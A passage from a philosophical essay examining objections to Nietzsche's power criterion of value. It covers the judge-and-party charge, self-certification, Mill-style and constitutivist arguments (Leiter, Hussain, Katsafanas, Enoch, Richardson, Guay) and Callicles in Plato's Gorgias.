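It also cancels the testimony of their opponents. In section 7 of the *First Essay*, the weak reply that only the wretched are good, and that the poor, the sick and the suffering are the only ones whom God will bless. They too have made a standard from their own condition. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche says that slaves honour patience, humility and kindness because these make a hard life bearable. If self-interest discredits the nobles' verdict, it discredits this one just as much. (Whether compassion has any better support than this is a question about how people defend it, and it needs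 its own discussion.)

Nietzsche has a stake in how value is measured, under the meanings of "power" that best fit his books. He might reply that the objection doesn't apply to him, since he was a historian of the nobles and not one of them. He had retired early from a professorship and had few readers while he was writing. If power were domination, he would have had almost none, and his praise of Cesare Borgia would be disinterested. But his contempt for Bismarck's empire shows that domination can't be his measure. If power is self-mastery, or the ability to make use of resistance, then by his own account he had a great deal of it, and he listed himself among the higher human beings.

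### Nietzsche brings the same charge

Nietzsche himself used this objection against others. The chapter on Socrates in *Twilight of the Idols* opens with the claim that the wisest men of every age have agreed that life is worthless. Nietzsche thinks their agreement shows only that they shared some bodily condition that disposed them to this verdict. He then argues more generally that judgements on the value of life, for or against, can never be true and are worth attention only as symptoms. The living can't judge life's value, he says, because they are "an interested party" and "not judges", and the dead can't "for a different reason", which he doesn't state.

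Nietzsche returns to the point in section 5 of "Morality as the Enemy of Nature", where he says that a judge of life's value would have to stand outside life and also know it as well as everybody who has ever lived. He adds that when we talk about values, life itself is valuing through us. In section 6 he says that the moralist who tells people how they ought to be draws his own face on the wall and declares "*ecce homo*" ("behold the man"). Nietzsche almost certainly remembered this passage when he wrote his autobiography later the same year and called it *Ecce Homo*.

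The same suspicion appears ten years earlier, in a passage of *Human, All Too Human* (1878) that Hussain points to. Nietzsche says there that every judgement on the value of life is unjust, and by the end of the passage he is talking about all evaluation. He says that perhaps we ought not to judge at all, if only we could live without likes and dislikes, but we can't. The most general version is in WP 675, the notebook entry on narrow perspectives.

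This doesn't obviously count against the power criterion. In *Twilight of the Idols* Nietzsche is discussing the value of life as a whole, whereas someone who ranks Goethe above a shopkeeper is comparing two lives. A man who has never left Switzerland can tell which of two Swiss mountains is taller even though he can't say how Switzerland compares with other countries. A defender of Nietzsche could argue that we can likewise rank lives from within life without being able to say what life itself is worth.

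Nietzsche says that we speak through the optics of life whenever we speak of values, which must include his own talk of them. He then moves from life as a whole to a particular kind of life, and diagnoses Christian morality as the way life looks to people in decline. This is a criticism only if we already think that ascending life is better than declining life. A Christian could accept the diagnosis and reply that the praise of strength is the way life looks to the strong. If both valuations are symptoms, we need some other reason to choose between them. WP 675 raises the same difficulty.

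Nietzsche's best reply is that nobody judges from outside life. The critic wants a judge with no stake in anything, but there has never been one. Chesterton and the shopkeeper have stakes too. If every standard comes from someone who lives and wants things, then having that origin is not a special fault of the standard of power.

This reply answers a critic who demands perfect impartiality. But it only makes the power criterion as good as its rivals, and Nietzsche wanted to show that the rivals were worse. It also confuses being outside life with being outside a particular dispute. A judge who eats what farmers grow can still settle a boundary dispute between two of them, as long as he owns neither field.

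### A measure for the measure

Nietzsche judges pity and equality by some other value, and a critic can ask what that value is worth. If it is power, and we defend power by a further value, such as the flourishing of mankind, the critic can ask about that too. Either this goes on forever, or we stop at some value and offer no reason for it, or we return to a value we have already used. Only the last is circular. A critic who simply keeps asking what each value is worth shows only that Nietzsche must stop somewhere, not that he argues in a circle.

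Other theories of value must also stop justifying their standards at some point. A utilitarian who judges everything by happiness faces the same question about happiness. The regress therefore gives no reason to prefer another standard to power, and it is the weakest of the four forms as an objection to the power criterion in particular.

The objection is more embarrassing for Nietzsche than for a utilitarian because he criticized others for ending their questioning too soon. In *Twilight of the Idols* he mocks philosophers for believing that the highest values can't have grown out of anything lower and must be their own cause. So he can't say that we needn't explain how power came to be valued, and his own history suggests that this began with warriors and landowners praising themselves.

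Tracing the standard of power to the vanity of the nobles doesn't refute it. Inferring that a value is worthless because it had a disreputable beginning is the genetic fallacy, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Ethics* notes that Nietzsche seems to have been aware of it. But by the same reasoning, the resentment of the weak doesn't by itself discredit compassion.

### High scores as evidence

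Self-certification is the attempt to support a standard by pointing out that the people who hold it score highest by it. Here, someone argues that power is the right standard because the Romans valued it and were so powerful. The objection is to the evidence for the verdict, whereas the judge-and-party objection is to the person giving it. The argument about the Romans would therefore be just as bad if a historian with no power made it.

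The circularity is bad because too many standards pass the test. Compassionate people tend to think compassion matters most, and they score highly for compassion. If some very tall people came to believe that height was the measure of a human being, they would score highly by that standard too. Since power, compassion and height all pass, we can't use the test to decide which of them is the right measure.

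Chesterton gives a comic example in *Heretics*, where the giant in "Jack the Giant-Killer" regards himself as the superman and thinks Jack a narrow, parochial person who is holding up progress. If the giant had two heads, he would quote the maxim that two heads are better than one. The maxim is a real one and the giant meets its standard, but he would hardly have thought of it if he had been born with one head. Chesterton doesn't notice that Jack has a similar difficulty, since by a good giant Jack means one who is any good to *us*.

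Nietzsche comes close to self-certification at the end of section 6 of "Morality as the Enemy of Nature". He says that life draws some advantage even from priests and bigots, asks what the advantage is, and replies that "we ourselves, we immoralists" are the answer, so he presents his own type as the good that came of bigotry. Building much on this one flourish would be unfair. Admirers of the power criterion argue this way more often than he does, usually by listing conquerors.

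Nietzsche also provides a good argument against it. In "The Four Great Errors" he discusses Cornaro, an Italian whose popular book recommended a very small diet as the way to a long and happy life. Nietzsche says Cornaro mistook the effect for the cause. His slow metabolism made him both live long and eat little. A scholar who tried the diet would soon ruin his health. Nietzsche says the same of virtue. A man's virtues result from his good constitution and don't produce it.

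If he is right, the same may be true of valuing power. People born with strength, confidence and a large estate will probably succeed, and will probably also come to admire strength, so the admiration needn't have contributed to the success. Someone without these advantages who adopts the nobles' standard may do as badly on it as the scholar did on Cornaro's diet. So the success of people who value power doesn't show that valuing power makes people powerful. Even if it did, we would still have to ask whether becoming powerful makes them better.

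A few pages later, Nietzsche warns against a related error, in which people accept an explanation because it relieves their fear and gives them a feeling of power, and then take this feeling as proof that the explanation is true. He is writing about beliefs, not values, so the warning doesn't automatically apply to the power criterion. But a reader drawn to that criterion because it makes him feel strong has some reason to be uneasy.

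Self-certification does have a small legitimate use. If people who made power their measure regularly became weak as a result, they would have a reason to stop using it, or at least to stop promoting it. Failing the test can therefore count against a standard, but passing it counts for very little. This damages the power criterion more than the other three forms of the objection do, because its defenders most naturally turn to success as evidence.

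### The commander, the nurse and the clockmaker

Suppose we can score people out of ten for power and compassion. A commander scores 9 for power and 2 for compassion, while a nurse scores 3 and 9. The commander thinks power is the measure of a human being, and the nurse thinks compassion is.

The commander wins 9 to 3 by his own standard, and the nurse wins 9 to 2 by hers. Both are sincere and apply their standards correctly. If the commander's victory is a reason to accept his standard, then the nurse's is a reason to accept hers, so these victories give us no reason to prefer either standard. The nurse's wider margin doesn't help her, because points of compassion and points of power are different units.

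Combining the scores doesn't avoid the problem. Let *w* be the weight given to power, with the rest going to compassion. The commander's total is 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*), and the nurse's is 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*). The commander scores higher whenever *w* is more than 7/13, or about 54 per cent. Even an equal weighting, which sounds neutral, puts the nurse ahead by 6 to 5.5, and the commander can reasonably ask who chose it. The dispute about standards has become a dispute about *w*, and each of them will favour the values that put them first.

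Now add a clockmaker, who scores 2 for power and 4 for compassion. He thinks about the matter and decides that power is the right measure.

| Judge | Power | Compassion | Standard the judge holds | Judge's place by that standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commander | 9 | 2 | Power | First |
| Nurse | 3 | 9 | Compassion | First |
| Clockmaker | 2 | 4 | Power | Last |

The commander and the clockmaker agree, but the clockmaker's verdict carries more weight. The commander's wish to come first could explain his opinion whether or not it is correct, but no such wish could explain the clockmaker's opinion, which puts him last.

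To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one of the two standards is correct and that each has a 50 per cent chance of being the one. If the commander would choose power 95 times in 100 whether or not it is correct, we learn nothing from his choice, and the chance that power is correct stays at 50 per cent. The clockmaker is under no such pressure. If he picks the correct standard 60 times in 100, whichever it is, then his choice of power raises the chance to 60 per cent.

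That would be some evidence, but far from proof, and even the figure of 60 is doubtful. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but to check the clockmaker's judgments about values we would already need to know the correct answers, which we were relying on him to provide. And if Nietzsche was an anti-realist, there is no correct standard for the clockmaker to find, and his verdict shows only that people can admire power without benefiting from admiring it.

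Coming last by a standard doesn't make the clockmaker neutral about it, because he may have other interests. Perhaps he grew up in a garrison town, or the commander's soldiers protect his shop, or he hopes to be hired to repair the regimental clocks.

We also shouldn't always believe people who rank themselves last. In *Heretics*, Chesterton defends the Christian kings who called themselves miserable sinners but also insisted on being called King of France. He thinks they were sincere, and perhaps they were. But humility is a Christian virtue, so a king who ranks himself low by the Christian standard may raise his rank slightly by doing so. The clockmaker is a better witness than the king because he gains no power by admitting that he has none.

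A commander who decided that compassion was the measure, and that the nurse was therefore the better human being, would be an even better witness, because his interests all point the other way. If a hundred clockmakers agreed, we would also give their verdict more weight than one man's, but if they all came from the same garrison town, their opinion might have a single cause. Nietzsche made this point about the sages who agreed that life was worthless, and it also applies to people who agree about power.

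## Whether value follows from what everyone seeks

The clockmaker's judgment in favor of power carries some weight because that standard ranks him last. A defender of Nietzsche would have a stronger case if he could show that everyone seeks power. If the commander, the nurse, the clockmaker and the shopkeeper all seek it already, whatever they tell themselves, then the standard belongs to all of them and not only to the strong. Similarly, the player who finishes last in a chess tournament has no grounds to complain that the rules for ranking players suit the champion, because he was trying to win too.

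Nietzsche often writes as if everyone seeks power. In the *Genealogy* he says that every animal instinctively looks for the conditions in which it can let out all its strength and feel most powerful. He adds that this path usually leads to misery, so he doesn't think animals want power as a means to happiness. But even if he is right about every animal, he needs an argument that what everyone seeks is good, and another to get from what is good to who ranks higher.

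### Mill's proof with power in place of happiness

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill tried to prove that happiness is the only thing good for its own sake. He argued that we show an object is visible by showing that people see it, and a sound is audible by showing that people hear it. In the same way, we show that something is desirable by showing that people desire it. He concluded that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, because it is the only thing people desire as an end.

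Schacht doesn't set out a proof like this for power. He writes that life, for Nietzsche, is part of a vast game, "the only game in town", and that the nature of the game fixes the standard for everything in it. Leiter replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that all life also obeys the laws of physics, and that nothing about value follows from that. He thinks Schacht must have something like Mill's proof in mind, and rebuilds the argument on that model:

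1. To show that something is desirable, show that people desire it.
2. Power is the only thing people desire for its own sake.
3. Something or other is desirable.
4. So power, and only power, is desirable.

Step 1 fails for power just as it fails for happiness. "Audible" means that people can hear something, so if people hear a sound, it is audible. But "desirable", in this argument, has to mean that people ought to desire something, and the fact that people desire something, such as cigarettes, doesn't show that they ought to.

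Leiter then offers a repair, which he calls the internalist constraint. It is the principle that something can be valuable for a person only if he is capable of caring about it. Many philosophers find this plausible. It would be odd to tell the shopkeeper that solitude on a mountain top is good for him if nothing he cares about, or could ever come to care about, would draw him there. With the constraint in place, the argument runs differently:

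1. Something can be valuable for a person only if he is capable of caring about it.
2. Power is the only thing he is capable of caring about for its own sake.
3. Something is valuable for him for its own sake.
4. So power, and nothing else, is valuable for him for its own sake.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The constraint in step 1 is open to doubt. A man in a deep depression may be unable to care about his friends, but most of us would still say their friendship is good for him. A defender can reply that he would care if he were well. But the more broadly we define what people can care about, the harder it is to accept step 2's claim that power is the only such thing.

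It isn't clear that Nietzsche accepted the constraint either. Reginster finds it in section 2 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, but Shaver (2022), in *Nietzsche on the value of power and pleasure*, points out that Nietzsche suggests there only that the value of selflessness may lie in a hidden kinship with selfishness, which doesn't concern what people can want.

The argument depends on step 3 because the constraint can only rule things out. Even if it rules out everything except power, power has value only if something does. A pessimist like Schopenhauer could say that power is the only thing we are able to want and that it isn't worth having. Nietzsche wanted to overcome pessimism, so he can't assume that it is false. In WP 25, a note of 1887 that Hussain quotes, he admits that he had been "a thorough-going nihilist" until then.

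If all three premises were true, the argument would defeat the judge-and-party objection. The standard would come from the shopkeeper's own capacities, so he could hardly complain that the commander had imposed it. Nobody would need to cite the Romans' success either. Whether the argument works therefore depends on step 2.

### Whether people want only power

Nietzsche says several times that life is will to power, and Zarathustra says he found this will wherever he found living things. But Nietzsche also writes as if it could be missing. In section 6 of *The Antichrist* he says that "where the will to power is lacking there is decline", and that mankind's highest values lack it. In section 17 he describes what happens when it declines, and in *Twilight of the Idols* he says that liberal institutions undermine it. Leiter concludes that Nietzsche did not think everyone aims at power, because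 if all our actions expressed the will to power, it could never be lacking.

Hussain answers in *The role of life in the Genealogy* that a will can decline without disappearing. A man may want power less than he used to and still want nothing else. In section 6, Nietzsche says that *values* lack the will to power, which Hussain takes to mean that they condemn it. Nietzsche defines life in the same passage as an instinct for power, so he would contradict himself if he allowed that something alive could lack it.

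This explains what Nietzsche says about values, but it explains what he says about decline less convincingly, because values only encourage the decline of living things. A passage in *Ecce Homo* is even harder to explain away, because Nietzsche lists affects, desires and the will to power among the terrible aspects of reality as if they were separate. Hussain accepts that this passage counts against the idea that a desire for power lies behind every other desire, and he gives up that idea.

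In section 36 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche asks his readers to suppose that nothing is given to us as real except our desires and passions, and that we could explain our whole instinctive life, and then every function of the body, as forms of the will to power. If so, he says, we would have earned the right to call all force will to power. Clark thinks the passage is ironic and doubts that Nietzsche accepted its premises. The bigger problem for Mill's argument is that the claim about our instincts is one of those premises. Nietzsche calls it his own thesis but gives no evidence for it here, so the passage doesn't support the argument.

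Doyle (2021), in *Nietzsche on Power and Value*, takes the extension to lifeless nature more seriously. She cites a section of *The Gay Science* in which Nietzsche compares human action to exploding powder. The match only releases a force that the powder already has, and Doyle argues that he ascribes a kind of willing to such forces. She may well be right about Nietzsche, but the wider claim makes the inference from what everything seeks to what is valuable look worse, since nobody supposes that exploding is good for gunpowder.

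Clark observes that Nietzsche first proposed the will to power as a psychological explanation, and it explains a good deal. In *The Gay Science* he says that we exercise power over people both by helping them and by hurting them, which explains the behavior of some philanthropists. But Mill's argument requires that the will to power explain everything people want. A father whose daughter has a fever would rather it went away overnight than nurse her through it heroically, even though he would then have nothing to overcome and no part in her recovery. He seems to want his daughter to be well. Leiter thinks a universal desire for power is about as implausible as a universal desire for pleasure, even if both motives are important. Ivan Soll has suggested that we may have more than one basic motive, which, as Shaver notes, would defeat the argument that power alone is good.

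A defender can still say that the father is seeking power, because his daughter's health extends his influence into the future, or because her illness makes him feel helpless. "Power" has enough meanings that any action can be explained this way. But in these broad senses the shopkeeper has power too, since he has mastered his appetites, secured his livelihood and arranged his street to his liking. If all that counts as power, it may be true that everyone seeks it, but the shopkeeper already has plenty. If only conquest and great creative work count, Goethe and Napoleon have far more power than he does, but plainly not everyone wants those things. The defender needs a single meaning of "power" on which everyone seeks it and the shopkeeper has little.

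### What life seeks, as opposed to what people want

Hussain saves the universal claim by applying it to life rather than to people's desires. He cites a note of 1888 in which Nietzsche writes that an amoeba stretches out its pseudopods to find something that resists it, not because it is hungry. It then tries to overcome what it finds and absorb it, and what we call feeding is only a by-product. An amoeba can't desire power or anything else, so Hussain concludes that by "will to power" Nietzsche means a tendency to grow, expand and dominate that living things have simply by being alive. Biologists speak in a similar way when they say that living things replicate themselves, without meaning that they all want offspring.

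On this reading, the father can want only his daughter's health and still be an instance of the will to power, so his case is no longer a counterexample. But the internalist constraint no longer helps the argument, because it concerns what a person can care about, and an amoeba's tendency doesn't involve caring about anything. If the shopkeeper's cells strive to expand but he doesn't care whether they do, the constraint gives no reason to call their expansion valuable for him.

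Hussain agrees that Nietzsche probably didn't reason by way of the constraint. He instead compares Nietzsche with Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who wrote that nature has placed us under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". For Bentham, pain and pleasure determine what we will do and also show what we ought to do, and they still govern anyone who claims to be free of them. Hussain thinks Nietzsche puts power in the place of pleasure. On this reading, once we stop believing in commands from beyond nature, we can only look to nature for direction, and we are by nature creatures that grow and dominate.

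This would also explain why Nietzsche never gives his own standard the treatment he gives to pity. In *Beyond Good and Evil* he says that a hermit always suspects a philosopher of stopping somewhere arbitrary and laying his spade aside too soon. Hussain asks why Nietzsche himself stops at life and power, and answers that Nietzsche thought nobody could dig further. According to the *Genealogy*, even people who condemn power do so because their tendency to dominate has found no other outlet.

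So the appeal to life is meant to end the regress in which any measure of value needs another measure to judge it. It would do so if being unable to escape a tendency gave us a reason to approve of it. But we can't escape gravity either, and that doesn't make it better to fall faster. And if replication is as basic to life as growth, the same reasoning makes the number of our descendants the measure of value. Hussain doesn't claim that the reasoning is valid, only that it tempted a great many people in the nineteenth century, including Karl Marx, who wrote that the working class had no ideals to realise and had only to set free a society that was already on its way. But Bentham's pleasure, Marx's communism and Nietzsche's power can't all be the natural standard of value.

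### Goodness as power, and water as H₂O

Hussain also describes a way for a reader of Nietzsche to avoid inferring value from striving, by identifying the two. Chemists studied the stuff that people called water, most of it impure, and found that people had fundamentally been tracking H₂O. Someone might investigate goodness in the same way. We take the good to be what we should pursue, and as living creatures we fundamentally pursue power. On this proposal, then, to be good is to be the kind of thing that enhances power.

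Hussain presents this as only one of several theories of value that a reader could find in Nietzsche. But it matters because it would make the power criterion a discovery about goodness rather than a hidden definition of it.

The problem is in the middle of the argument. H₂O qualifies as water because it is the stuff that fills the lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst, which is what we had in mind when we asked what water was. But when we ask what goodness is, we have in mind what we *should* pursue, and the proposal tells us what we *do* pursue. Mill's proof has the same gap, and it remains even if the result is called an identity.

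The samples are also a problem. A chemist can tell people that some of what they call water is really gin, but if nearly every lake had turned out to contain something other than H₂O, he would have concluded that water was that other thing. Nietzsche complains that modern Europeans apply the word "good" mostly to things that reduce power, such as pity and humility. By the chemist's method, Nietzsche ought to conclude that goodness is whatever those things have in common. Hussain would answer that the weak praise pity and humility because their own striving for power is frustrated. But this explains why people call certain things good, not what those things are, just as thirst explains much of our interest in water but not what water is.

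### Nietzsche's question to the Stoics

The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome told people to live according to nature. Nietzsche mocks this in section 9 of *Beyond Good and Evil*. He says nature is wasteful and indifferent, without purpose, mercy or justice, and nobody could live like that. If the Stoics meant only that we should live according to life, he objects that nobody could live any other way, and asks, "Why make a principle of what you yourselves are and must be?"

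The question applies at least as well to anyone who argues that we should value power because we can't help seeking it. Shaver connects it with a point that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick made against egoists who held both that people always pursue their own greatest pleasure and that they ought to. Sidgwick replied that a rule of reason must be one we can break. If it is a law of psychology that I always pursue my own pleasure, there is no point in telling me to do so. Likewise, if the shopkeeper necessarily seeks power, nobody needs to urge him to, and if he doesn't, the argument's premise is false.

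The best reply is that people can fail at what they can't help trying to do. Someone who can't help trying to sing in tune may still sing flat, and a teacher can tell him so. Hussain thinks section 9 supports his reading for a similar reason. Nietzsche believes we obey life even when we preach against it, so he sees no point in commanding us to obey it. But he can still ask whether a morality helps living things grow or hinders them.

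That answers Sidgwick, but it limits what Nietzsche can claim. The singing teacher can tell his pupil how to do better at something the pupil already wants, but he can't show him that singing in tune is worth wanting. If the will to power is like this, Nietzsche can advise the shopkeeper on how to become more powerful, but not tell him that he *ought* to aim at power. To justify that "ought", he would need to show that the aim itself creates a standard the shopkeeper has to accept.

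### Action and resistance

Paul Katsafanas, an American philosopher, tries to show that value does follow from what everyone seeks. His theory is a form of constitutivism, which derives standards for action from what it is to act. It relies on the idea of a constitutive aim, an aim that something must have to count as an action. In the usual example, someone who moves chess pieces about because he likes the sound isn't playing chess. A player must aim at checkmate, so checkmate is a standard of success for every player, whatever else he wants from the game.

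Constitutivists disagree about which aim all actions share. J. David Velleman proposed that we aim to make sense of ourselves, and Christine Korsgaard that we aim to hold ourselves together as unified agents. Katsafanas (2013), in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, says that a successful theory needs an account of action modest enough to be believable and rich enough to produce definite results, and that the existing theories don't manage both. He takes his own account from Nietzsche. Put in steps, it goes roughly like this:

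1. When people act on reflection, drives such as curiosity or aggression help to move them.
2. A drive seeks its own activity, and any particular object is only an occasion for that activity. A curious scholar who solves one puzzle soon wants another.
3. Someone who wants to keep up an activity wants there to be obstacles in it, and wants to overcome them.
4. So whenever people act in this way, they aim, among other things, to meet and overcome resistance.
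5. Whoever has an aim has a standard of success, and some reason to live up to it.
6. So everyone who acts has some reason to seek and overcome resistance.

Katsafanas, like Reginster, takes Nietzsche's will to power to mean overcoming resistance. He wants his conclusion to be both universal and authoritative. *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* explains that a claim is universal if it applies to all agents, and authoritative if it applies to them regardless of their particular preferences, goals and characters. So the shopkeeper can't excuse himself from such a claim by saying that he prefers a quiet life. If the argument works, it removes the judge-and-party objection, because the standard comes from agency, which the shopkeeper shares with Napoleon. It also ends the regress at an aim that no agent can give up.

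Huddleston (2016), in *Normativity and the will to power*, questions each stage of the theory: whether actions have a constitutive aim, what it is if they do, and what would follow from it about reasons. The doubts about the aim are easy to share. A man with a headache who struggles to open a childproof bottle of aspirin overcomes resistance, but he would much rather the cap had come straight off. A reviewer, in *The Nietzschean Self* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), calls it a "rather incredible claim" that every human action aims at overcoming resistance.

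Katsafanas can answer that taking the aspirin is a small part of a larger activity. The man wants to be rid of his headache so that he can get back to writing his book, and he does want the book to be difficult. This answer works for him, but it doesn't cover people with headaches who want only to lie down.

Katsafanas also suggests that to act is to make a change in the world, and that any change involves overcoming some resistance. Shaver accepts that this may be so, but replies that it doesn't show that anyone *aims* to meet resistance. A man who walks through snow to post a letter has to push the snow aside, but he would have posted the letter just as gladly if there had been no snow.

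Katsafanas draws on psychological research into motivation as well as on Nietzsche. Such research could show that people often choose hard tasks over easy ones and are happier for it. But a constitutive aim has to be present in every action, so a result about most people, or about most of what they do, supports only the weaker claim that resistance is one of the things human beings like. It also would not show that they like resistance for its own sake. Shaver quotes Sidgwick, who noticed that the pleasures of pursuit often matter more to us than those of attainment, and that a person playing a game at first wants the pleasant excitement of the struggle. Sidgwick, a hedonist, took these to be facts about pleasure.

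Even if every action had the aim, step 5 would still need defending. Alex Silk's review of *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how Katsafanas grants Velleman and Korsgaard their conceptions of action but denies that their conclusions about reasons follow. A critic can treat Katsafanas the same way, granting that the shopkeeper always has some slight taste for difficulty and asking why this gives him a reason to indulge it. People have aims they would be better off without. For example, a man who can't enter a room without trying to dominate the conversation has a standard of success, but he needs to care less about meeting it.

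The best reply is that this man can judge his habit by other aims, whereas nobody can give up the aims that make him an agent. The argument must therefore show that the aim is constitutive of agency, not just very common. This is also why a question raised by the philosopher David Enoch has had so much attention.

### Why be an agent?

Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent if agency has these aims built in. He imagines a "shmagent", a creature that does nearly everything agents do but lacks the aim that is supposed to define action. If Katsafanas tells the shopkeeper that he isn't really acting unless he aims to overcome resistance, the shopkeeper can reply that he is happy to "shmact" instead.

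Constitutivists answer that nobody is in a position to choose whether to be an agent. A chess player can quit the game, but someone deliberating about whether to be an agent is already acting as one, and he would still be acting as one if he decided against it. Enoch replies that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to win it. A prisoner forced to play chess for the rest of his life could be indifferent to checkmate without making a mistake.

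The constitutivists are right that the shopkeeper can't step outside agency to ask his question, but he can ask it as an agent. He has many aims, and he can want to know how much weight to give one of them. His deliberating shows only that he is an agent in the modest sense of someone who considers what to do and does it, not that he seeks resistance. Katsafanas said that a good theory has to be both modest and rich. In the reply to Enoch, the modest account of agency makes it inescapable, and the rich account brings in power. Unless Katsafanas can show that anyone who is an agent in the modest sense is also one in the rich sense, the shopkeeper can accept that he can't avoid being an agent and still decline to seek resistance.

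Hussain adds that constitutivism is neutral about what values are. A realist could accept it, and so could someone who thinks that calling a thing good only expresses an attitude. So even a successful version would show only that all agents share a commitment, not that Goethe's superiority is a fact independent of what anyone thinks. A shared commitment might be enough for an argument with the shopkeeper, but it is less than Schacht claims for Nietzsche.

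### Values already in us

Richardson tries to do without a special theory of action. In *Nietzsche's Values* (2020), as Doyle summarises it, he treats values as signs that living things set up to steer by in their pursuit of power. A drive to eat has one set of signs and a drive for social standing has another. Richardson thinks Nietzsche doesn't believe in values that exist apart from valuing, so Nietzsche can recommend his own values only by appealing to something his readers already value. Richardson says this is truth and power, which we value so deeply that we have no prospect of giving them up, and which guide what we do with our other values. If the shopkeeper faced the truth about where his morality came from, and saw how badly it served his own growth, he would have a reason of his own to revise it.

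Guay (2021), in *Coulda Nietzsche Shoulda*, denies that this can privilege some values over others. He imagines Saul, who drives a Prius, worries about being a good parent, takes the occasional very long lunch and is content with his values, and asks why Saul should change them. The reason can't be that he already holds Nietzsche's values, since then he would have nothing to change. It can't be that they lie deep in him. Saul's fear of clusters of small holes comes from the root of his animal nature, and this doesn't make lotus pods bad. It can't be that he would approve of the new values once he had them, since he is afraid that in old age he will come to approve of things he now finds abhorrent. Governing other values doesn't privilege a value either. Saul's wish to be as thin as a model governs his attitude to his appetite, and he is glad that the wish has so little effect.

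Guay also considers the reply that Saul ought at least to be consistent. But if a mind contains only drives, a contradiction is just a conflict between two of them. Saul can live with that, as he can live with wanting both to sleep more and to get more work done. More generally, Guay argues that the values Richardson appeals to are either things people happen to value, which carry no special authority, or things they are right to value, which already had authority before the appeal to life.

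Richardson's best defence is that we can persuade people only by starting from what they care about. If Saul can't stop valuing truth and power, no reason could be better than one that starts from them. Guay partly agrees, since he says that people often revise some of their values in the light of others. But he thinks this works only when they regard the values they start from as authoritative and not just as strong. That seems right. Saul would listen to an argument that his driving was bad for his children, because he already thinks his children matter. If someone showed him that his love for them came from a craving for power, he might be more inclined to distrust the craving than to promote it. So Richardson can use power to criticise Saul's other values only if Saul still endorses power after recognising its role in them. Some readers will endorse it, and they will have a reason to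 reconsider their morality, but those readers already shared Nietzsche's taste.

### From a shared aim to the rank of persons

Even if one of these arguments worked, it would still have to show that Goethe ranks above the shopkeeper. The repaired version of Mill's proof doesn't show this, because its conclusion is about what is valuable *for* a person. If power is good for everyone, as food is, Goethe and the shopkeeper each have reason to want their own. Having more of it doesn't make either the higher being, just as being better fed wouldn't. If someone argued from each person's power to the general power, as Mill did with happiness, a unit of power would count the same in the shopkeeper as in Goethe, and the best policy might be to strengthen many shopkeepers.

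Equating goodness with power produces a strange ranking. If being good means tending to enhance power, a teacher who makes thirty pupils stronger may be better than any of them, though she has no more power than before. A nurse also ranks well, since she helps patients regain their strength.

Katsafanas's argument applies to actions, which succeed in one respect when the agent meets and overcomes resistance. By that measure, a shopkeeper who rebuilt his business after a bankruptcy may have done better than Goethe did on the many mornings when verses came easily. To rank the two men, we would have to add up each man's successes over a lifetime, and we have no common unit for recovering from a bankruptcy and writing verses.

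Richardson finds a hierarchy of human types in Nietzsche, with an ordinary herd at the bottom, a new nobility ruling it, and the philosopher who creates values above both. But Richardson also holds that the superman's values have authority only because they suit the superman's own case. The shopkeeper can accept that and add that his own values suit him. Doyle thinks a drive has power in itself, even when nothing comes of it. She cites Nietzsche's remarks about higher natures who wait all their lives for a call to action that never arrives. If she is right, success at a shared aim doesn't settle a person's rank anyway, because someone might belong among the highest without achieving anything.

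A defender could still say that, unlike chess or keeping a shop, agency is something we engage in all our lives, so whoever is best at it is best at being a person. This is the most promising way to get from a shared aim to a ranking of persons, and it is at least not circular. But the ranking then depends on everything that acting well involves, and Katsafanas himself thinks that involves more than power. He gives action another constitutive aim, that the agent approve of what he is doing and still approve when he learns more about his motives. A contented shopkeeper who understood himself could achieve that aim very well.

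## The victory of the weak as a test from history and biology

Nietzsche himself says that the people he ranks lowest keep winning. This is a problem if power makes one type of person higher than another, because we might then hope to identify the higher type by seeing who wins. Such a test would require no theory of action and no guesses about what people secretly want.

### Callicles and the many

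Plato described this difficulty in the fourth century BC. In his *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), an Athenian called Callicles tells Socrates that the weak make the laws because there are more of them. They make the laws in their own interest, and they frighten stronger men out of taking more than an equal share by calling it unjust. Callicles says it is right by nature for the better to have the advantage over the worse. His evidence is the behaviour of animals and states, and the example of the Persian king Xerxes, who marched against Greece by the right of the stronger. Xerxes is an odd choice, because an alliance of small Greek cities drove him out.

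Socrates asks whether "better", "superior" and "stronger" all mean the same, and Plato has Callicles answer that they do. Socrates then argues as follows:

1. The stronger are the better.
2. The many are stronger than the one, since they impose their laws on him.
3. So the many are better, and what they lay down is just by nature.
4. The many lay down that equal shares are just, and that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
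5. So equality is just by nature and not only by convention.

Socrates shows only that anyone who believes step 1 has to accept equality too; he doesn't believe step 1 himself. Callicles protests that he never meant that "a pack of slaves", useless except perhaps for their physical strength, could make law by getting together. When Socrates presses him, Callicles says that the better are "the more excellent", which Socrates calls mere words. Callicles then tries "the wiser", and after that men who are wise in public affairs and manly enough to carry out their plans. Socrates later complains that Callicles never says the same thing about the same subject. Each new answer is more plausible than strength, but each gives up the claim that strength is what makes people better.

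Nietzsche counts self-mastery as power, whereas Callicles thinks that people who rule themselves are simpletons. They also disagree about who makes the laws. In section 11 of the *Second Essay* of the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche says that strong and aggressive men founded the law to restrain the vengefulness of weaker ones. But he still has to deal with Socrates' point against Callicles that the weak may be stronger when they act together.

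### One strong man and thirty weak ones

Suppose one man has a strength of 10 and thirty others have a strength of 1 each. He beats any of them one on one. If they attack him together and their strengths add up, they beat him by 30 to 10. Who counts as "the stronger" therefore depends on whether we compare individuals or groups.

People in a crowd get in one another's way, so their strengths rarely add up this neatly. If the thirty can use only a fraction *c* of their combined strength, they win when 30*c* is greater than 10, that is, when *c* is more than a third. A drilled militia would probably manage that, but a mob might not. The result depends on organisation, and organised capacity is one of the things Nietzsche means by power.

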